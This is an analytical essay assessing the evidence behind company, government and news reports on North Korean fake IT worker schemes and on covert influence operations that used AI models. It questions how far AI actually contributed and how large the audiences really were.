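Lakshmanan's article on the sanctions covered the identities, front companies and laptop farms without mentioning AI. SecurityWeek's *US Announces Sanctions Against North Korean Fake IT Worker Network*, about the same sanctions, states that the operatives "relied on stolen identities and AI". Lakshmanan's article has less about technology and covers only the people and companies involved and the wider scheme's known methods.

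A week later, The Hacker News (2025) reported an indictment of five people. Prosecutors alleged that the defendants and their partners had obtained work from at least 64 US companies between April 2018 and August 2024, and that ten of those companies had paid at least $866,255. Jin Sung-Il, a North Korean, allegedly used a Mexican man's identity, with the man's consent, to get a job paying $120,000 a year. According to the article, an American defendant's company then sent a staffing firm eight invoices totaling about $75,709 for Jin's work.

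The article's account of the indictment describes no use of AI. The defendants may still have used it, since prosecutors can prove wire fraud without showing how somebody wrote a CV. But the scheme was already working on a large scale before chatbots could write convincing applications. Jin applied for the job in June 2021, almost a year and a half before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Microsoft cited a US government finding that more than 300 American companies had unknowingly employed North Korean workers between 2020 and 2022.

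The case of Christina Chapman, who ran a laptop farm at her home in Arizona, involved a similar number of companies. When a court unsealed the charges in May 2024, HR Dive reported allegations that the scheme had used the identities of more than 60 Americans, defrauded over 300 companies and generated at least $6.8 million. Prosecutors later raised the sum to $17 million, the figure in ITPro's *North Korean IT workers*. Chapman received a prison sentence of about eight years for offences involving falsified employment forms and stolen identities.

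The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Facilitators of DPRK IT Worker Fraud Targeting U.S. Businesses* puts the scheme's revenue at nearly $800 million in 2024 alone. The sums in the January 2025 indictment, the Chapman case and a December 2024 indictment of 14 North Koreans, who allegedly made $88 million over six years, add up to only about $106 million. The Treasury must have used other information too, so its estimate doesn't have the same support as the sums in the court cases.

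Some workers also steal data. In January 2025 the FBI warned that workers had held stolen code for ransom after employers discovered them, and had sometimes published it. Reports of AI use at this stage mostly concern malware. The Hacker News wrote in March 2026 that those behind the IT worker threat had used AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks, to build fake company websites and develop malware. Microsoft attributed this to Coral Sleet, a group it tracks separately from Jasper Sleet. Microsoft also described attackers' use of agents as early experimentation that it had "not yet observed at scale", but The Hacker News left out this caveat.

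### Whether AI wins the jobs

None of these companies or agencies measured how many jobs North Koreans won because of AI. That would require comparing the success of similar applications made with and without AI. The records may exist, since Flare and IBM found that workers log their applications in timesheets, and Microsoft's repository contained a tracking sheet of work and payments. Even simply comparing offers per application before and after 2022 would be more informative than listing more of the tools workers use.

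The companies that publish such lists also profit from concern about the workers. Okta wrote that its research had directly influenced the identity checks it sells, and in its April 2026 report Microsoft recommended its own products for detecting the workers. Guilty pleas and payment records confirm that the scheme exists and makes money, but the court cases offer much less support for the companies' claims about AI, so a commercial bias in those claims would be harder to detect.

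Microsoft said it hadn't seen combined voice and video deepfakes, and Okta disclosed the limits of its login data. Both admissions weaken the companies' sales pitches, which is some reason to trust their reports. The documented cases give employers more reason to check identities, delivery addresses and login locations than to buy a deepfake detector, which at KnowBe4 would probably have found a real face.

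## Influence operations: what platforms and governments disclose

Most of the evidence on influence operations comes from the companies whose services the operators used, because someone who reads a propaganda post usually has only the post and may never learn who wrote it, while an employer that hires an impostor can give investigators a contract, payroll records and a laptop. Since 2024, these companies have included the developers of AI models.

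### The disclosures of 2024

AI companies began regularly disclosing influence operations in May 2024, when OpenAI published *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024). It described five operations that the company had cut off in three months: two from Russia, one from China, one from Iran and one run by STOIC, a commercial company in Israel. The operators used OpenAI's models to write and translate comments and articles, invent biographies for fake accounts and debug code. None relied on AI alone, as they also posted text they had written themselves and memes they had copied. Some carelessly published the models' refusal messages.

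OpenAI rated the operations on the Breakout Scale, a scale from 1 to 6 developed at the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. Category One is activity on a single platform with no sign of spreading further. Category Two can cover several platforms but does not reach authentic communities, while Category Three shows some signs of reaching them. These lower categories describe how far material spreads, not whether it persuades anyone. None of the five operations scored above 2.

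The next day, The Hacker News' *OpenAI, Meta, and TikTok Crack Down on Covert Influence Campaigns, Some AI-Powered* (2024) covered OpenAI's report together with takedowns by Meta and the video app TikTok. The word "some" is a useful qualification, but "AI-Powered" is too strong for operations that used AI text alongside many other kinds of material.

The Hacker News' topic page *Disinformation* lists the year's later disclosures. In July the US Department of Justice announced that it had seized two internet domains and searched the 968 fake X accounts of a Russian bot farm. In August OpenAI banned accounts linked to Storm-2035, an Iranian operation that wrote about candidates on both sides of the US presidential election. Most of its social media posts received few or no likes, shares or comments. In October OpenAI said it had disrupted more than 20 operations and deceptive networks since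 January. Not all of them were influence operations, since the total includes people who used ChatGPT to debug malware. The Hacker News reported the lack of engagement near the top of its August and October articles.

### Peer Review and the hundred personas

OpenAI's "Peer Review" case, from February 2025, was mainly about surveillance. The Hacker News reported that a set of accounts used ChatGPT to write descriptions and analyse documents for a tool that would monitor social media for anti-China protests in the West and send the results to the Chinese authorities. Because a monitoring tool has no audience, the case provides no evidence of how far AI propaganda spreads, although the article's headline refers to "Surveillance and Influence Campaigns".

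Lakshmanan writes that the tool is "said to likely originate from China" but states as fact that one of Meta's Llama models powers it. OpenAI doesn't run Llama and presumably never saw the tool working. It had the users' own descriptions and documents. Those users may have had a reason to exaggerate, since their network promoted surveillance tools, which is partly why OpenAI named it Peer Review.

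AI had a larger part in the case that Anthropic disclosed in spring 2025. Unknown operators used Claude to "orchestrate" 100 personas on Facebook and X for what Anthropic called an "influence-as-a-service" business. The personas promoted moderate political views that supported or undermined European, Iranian, Emirati and Kenyan interests. For example, they praised the Emirates as a place to do business and criticised European regulation. The range of causes suggests that the business had several clients. Anthropic judged the operators' motive to be financial.

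The Hacker News used "100+" in its headline and 100 in the text, a trivial difference. More importantly, readers could easily mistake its statement that the personas "engaged with '10s of thousands' of authentic accounts" for a measure of audience size. The figure describes how active the personas were, since a persona that comments on a stranger's post has engaged with that account even if the stranger never notices. The article also reports that the operators valued longevity over "vitality", presumably a slip for "virality". The correct word would have made clear that the operators weren't trying to produce a hit, so the absence of one wouldn't count as failure.

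### Meta's three networks

Meta's *Q1 2025 Adversarial Threat Report* (2025) gives fuller numbers than either AI company does. It describes three networks that Meta removed from Facebook and Instagram.

| Origin and target | Removed | Followers (Facebook pages; Instagram) | Advertising | AI use reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romania, aimed at Romania | 658 Facebook and 2 Instagram accounts, 14 pages | 18,300; 40 | $177,000 | None |
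| Iran, aimed at Azerbaijan and Turkey | 17 Facebook and 21 Instagram accounts, 22 pages | 44,000; 63,000 | $70 | None |
| China, aimed at Myanmar, Taiwan and Japan | 157 Facebook and 17 Instagram accounts, 19 pages, 1 group | 7,800; 700 | None reported | Profile photos of some accounts, "likely" |

The second paragraph of The Hacker News' *Meta Disrupts Influence Ops* (2025) quotes the most important finding, Meta's statement that it removed the networks before they built authentic audiences. The article also reports that most of the Romanian network's comments got no response from real users.

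The Hacker News filed its article under "Artificial Intelligence", but Meta's report hardly supports that tag. The only use of AI in the report is for profile photos. Meta wrote that "some" of the Chinese accounts used photos "likely" made with AI, whereas The Hacker News wrote that the operators "have been found to use AI to create profile photos". The article's other mention of AI is OpenAI's 2024 ban on Storm-2035, an operation that had used ChatGPT. The Hacker News wrote that the Iranian network "has been attributed to" Storm-2035, but Meta had only "found links" between the two, and The Record, a security news site, wrote "linked". Such a link doesn't show that the Iranian network's Facebook accounts used ChatGPT.

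The article also attributes all 18,300 followers to one Romanian page, although Meta's figure is the number of accounts that followed at least one of the 14 pages. It leaves out the $177,000 spent on advertising, probably the most newsworthy number in Meta's report. People can see an advertisement without following a page or replying to a comment, so readers can learn little about what the money bought from the finding that the comments failed. Meta sold the advertisements and could presumably have estimated how many people saw them, but it published no estimate.

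Meta's conclusion that the Iranian network had not built an authentic audience also needs some caution. The network had 63,000 Instagram followers. Meta could be right if most of them were fake, but it didn't estimate how many were.

### The International Burke Institute

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia*, published on 25 August 2026, describes a supposed think tank called the International Burke Institute. Its website gave an address in Israel, listed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts and ranked countries on a "sovereignty" index that favoured Russia.

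ChatGPT had a limited role. The operators prompted it in Russian to write social media posts promoting the website, replies to Substack users, and German-language posts for a Telegram channel. One operator also used it to design logos for a dozen Telegram channels and summarise their posts. OpenAI wrote that its models had not generated the website's articles or country reports. Of 36 articles it checked, 34 were copies of work published elsewhere, some credited to the wrong people. One article, apparently copied from the Migration Policy Institute, appeared under the name and photograph of an Australian professor of food chemistry.

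The Hacker News' *Influence Operation*, another topic page, carries the opening of the site's article from the following day. The headline describes the accounts as "Used to Run Influence Operation", whereas OpenAI's phrase was "used to promote" the institute. The first sentence is more exact because it limits ChatGPT's contribution to posts and comments. The opening also quotes OpenAI on the copied academic work and the "relatively small audiences", but it doesn't mention that OpenAI had ruled out its models as the source of the website's text. Paganini (2026), in *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation*, made that point directly and called AI's role "narrower but still useful".

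OpenAI placed the operation at the lower end of Category Three. Typical posts got few views, though The Hacker News reported that the Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. Those follower counts aren't evidence that AI-written propaganda found readers, because for most of the channels, the only ChatGPT output OpenAI described was a logo and summaries for the operator.

OpenAI judged that the accounts "very likely" came from Russia. The website's text offers some support, since one article referred to Germany's "Svetofor coalition", using the Russian word for traffic light, which a German or English speaker would have translated. But the word exists in several Slavic languages, so it doesn't prove a Russian origin by itself. OpenAI didn't name an organisation behind the accounts or say how many accounts there were. It also couldn't determine how a handful of real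 people in Israel who seemed to represent the institute were connected to the operators.

### What a platform can see

Meta investigated the same institute after a tip from OpenAI. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes fake analysts and journalists on Instagram who had AI-generated portraits and spoke to the camera in AI videos. OpenAI's report mentions none of this. Meta also listed "bios, research articles, and/or graphics" among the AI-generated material that supported the personas. OpenAI could rule out only its own models, so another company's model may have written some of the institute's text.

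Meta also reported removing 7 Facebook accounts, 9 pages and 8 Instagram accounts, with about 200 followers on each service. It traced $6,400 in advertising, some of it paid in Guatemalan quetzales. Meta published these figures after The Hacker News' article appeared, so the article could not have included them.

An AI company can see prompts, replies, uploaded files and login details, and can search the internet for posts that match its model's output. This sometimes exposes plans that a social network would never see. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to plan an operation against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user later asked it to edit status reports, which suggested that the operation had gone ahead without it. The reports also described an effort that involved at least hundreds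 of staff and thousands of fake accounts, and that used Chinese models running on local machines.

OpenAI knew about those other models only because the user mentioned them. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) is a case study of a Russian operation that made videos for YouTube and TikTok. The company could see that the operators were trying to use other companies' tools but couldn't confirm which ones they chose. A social network, by contrast, sees the finished picture and has to infer how somebody made it.

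Neither kind of company can see whether a reader's opinion changed. View and follower counts are poor measures of persuasion, and they may have little to do with AI. OpenAI reported in February 2026 that some AI-generated posts received tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch received almost none. The popularity of the accounts that posted them appeared to matter more than the use of AI. To measure persuasion, researchers would have to compare people who saw the posts with similar people who didn't.

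Some operations do draw engagement. Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026) covers an Iranian network of political meme accounts that about 79,400 Instagram accounts followed. Meta rated its reach as "moderate" and its engagement as "meaningful but limited". Only some of the content was AI-generated, so here too the followers can't be attributed to AI.

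Meta identified some use of generative AI in every influence network covered by its August 2026 report. An "Artificial Intelligence" tag would therefore suit that report better than the 2025 report, but readers would still learn little from it, because Meta's finding covers everything from a single profile photo to automated production of text and video.

### Companies as judges of their own cases

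All this evidence is open to question because the companies choose which cases to publish, hold the underlying data and assess the results themselves. An AI developer benefits from appearing vigilant and from finding that its product didn't help propagandists reach anyone.

OpenAI had an unusually direct stake in its June 2026 disclosure. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts that likely came from China. The first, which OpenAI named "Data Center Bandwagon", wrote comments and made images for X claiming that data centres were raising Americans' electricity bills. Its operators probably worked for a private Chinese company with provincial governments as clients. The second, "Tech and Tariffs", produced comments and cartoons against American trade policy. Its users wrote like people in China's public security system,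 but OpenAI couldn't establish which institution they belonged to.

OpenAI found no meaningful spread from the first operation and rated the second Category One. It still called the targeting significant, arguing that AI infrastructure is a foundation of American technological leadership. OpenAI depends on data centres, so it has an interest in how the public regards their critics. It acknowledged that the debate was legitimate and that concerns about energy prices already existed. Its evidence shows only that some Chinese operators joined the debate and received very little attention.

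A set of X accounts also targeted OpenAI, falsely claiming that ChatGPT users' data had been compromised. None appeared to have posted text from OpenAI's models, so the company couldn't match their posts to prompts as it usually does. It said they were "likely" tied to the "Tech and Tariffs" network because they reposted its accounts and because accounts from both groups quoted the same stranger's post within hours. That evidence reasonably supports "likely", but it is weaker than a matching prompt.

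The best answer to the objection is evidence from outside the companies. In 2022, Meta connected the Russian firm Social Design Agency to Doppelganger, a campaign that imitated news websites. In September 2024, as The Hacker News reported, the Justice Department seized 32 Doppelganger domains and accused the same firm and two others of working for the Russian Presidential Administration. In the bot farm case, prosecutors alleged that an employee of the state broadcaster RT had devised the scheme with help from an officer of Russia's Federal Security Service, and that the operators had used AI to create profiles of invented Americans. These are allegations, and investigators may have drawn on the companies' research. But prosecutors can search accounts and seize domains, and they named institutions, whereas OpenAI usually names only a country.

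Governments have their own interests, and American prosecutors are unlikely to pursue an ally. The *Disinformation* page of Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, summarises its October 2025 study of PRISONBREAK, an operation that used AI and aimed to bring about the overthrow of the Iranian government. Citizen Lab concluded that an Israeli government body, or a private subcontractor working closely with one, was "most likely" responsible. In an earlier study, it attributed at least 123 websites posing as local news outlets to a Chinese public relations firm because the sites shared digital infrastructure with the firm's own website. Outside researchers can investigate such operations without access to anyone's AI prompts, but they can often say only who was probably responsible.

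This outside evidence supports the companies' findings that these operations exist and that some use AI. It gives much less support to their findings about audiences, because a court filing about who registered a domain doesn't measure how many people read the posts.

In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a Russian operation in Latin America, "Dark Clark", and an Iranian one, "Bogus Bylines". OpenAI rated the Russian operation Category Five, the first it had disrupted at that level, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* (2026) reports that the Iranian operators used ChatGPT to edit and pitch nearly 100 articles that real news outlets published under invented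 journalists' names.

The higher rating doesn't mean that AI-written propaganda had started to work. The Russian operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to a superior, although they also used it to make fake leaked documents. They ran a research centre whose staff in Latin America apparently didn't know who they worked for. In *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, Antoniuk (2026) reported that much of the centre's published work seemed to be those employees' original research.

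The Hacker News may not have covered either the June or the October report, though it could have filed a story under another label. As of mid-November 2026, the newest article on its influence operation page was the one about the Burke Institute, and the one before it was on Meta's three networks from May 2025. A reader who relied on that page would have last read about "relatively small audiences" six weeks before OpenAI disclosed its first Category Five.
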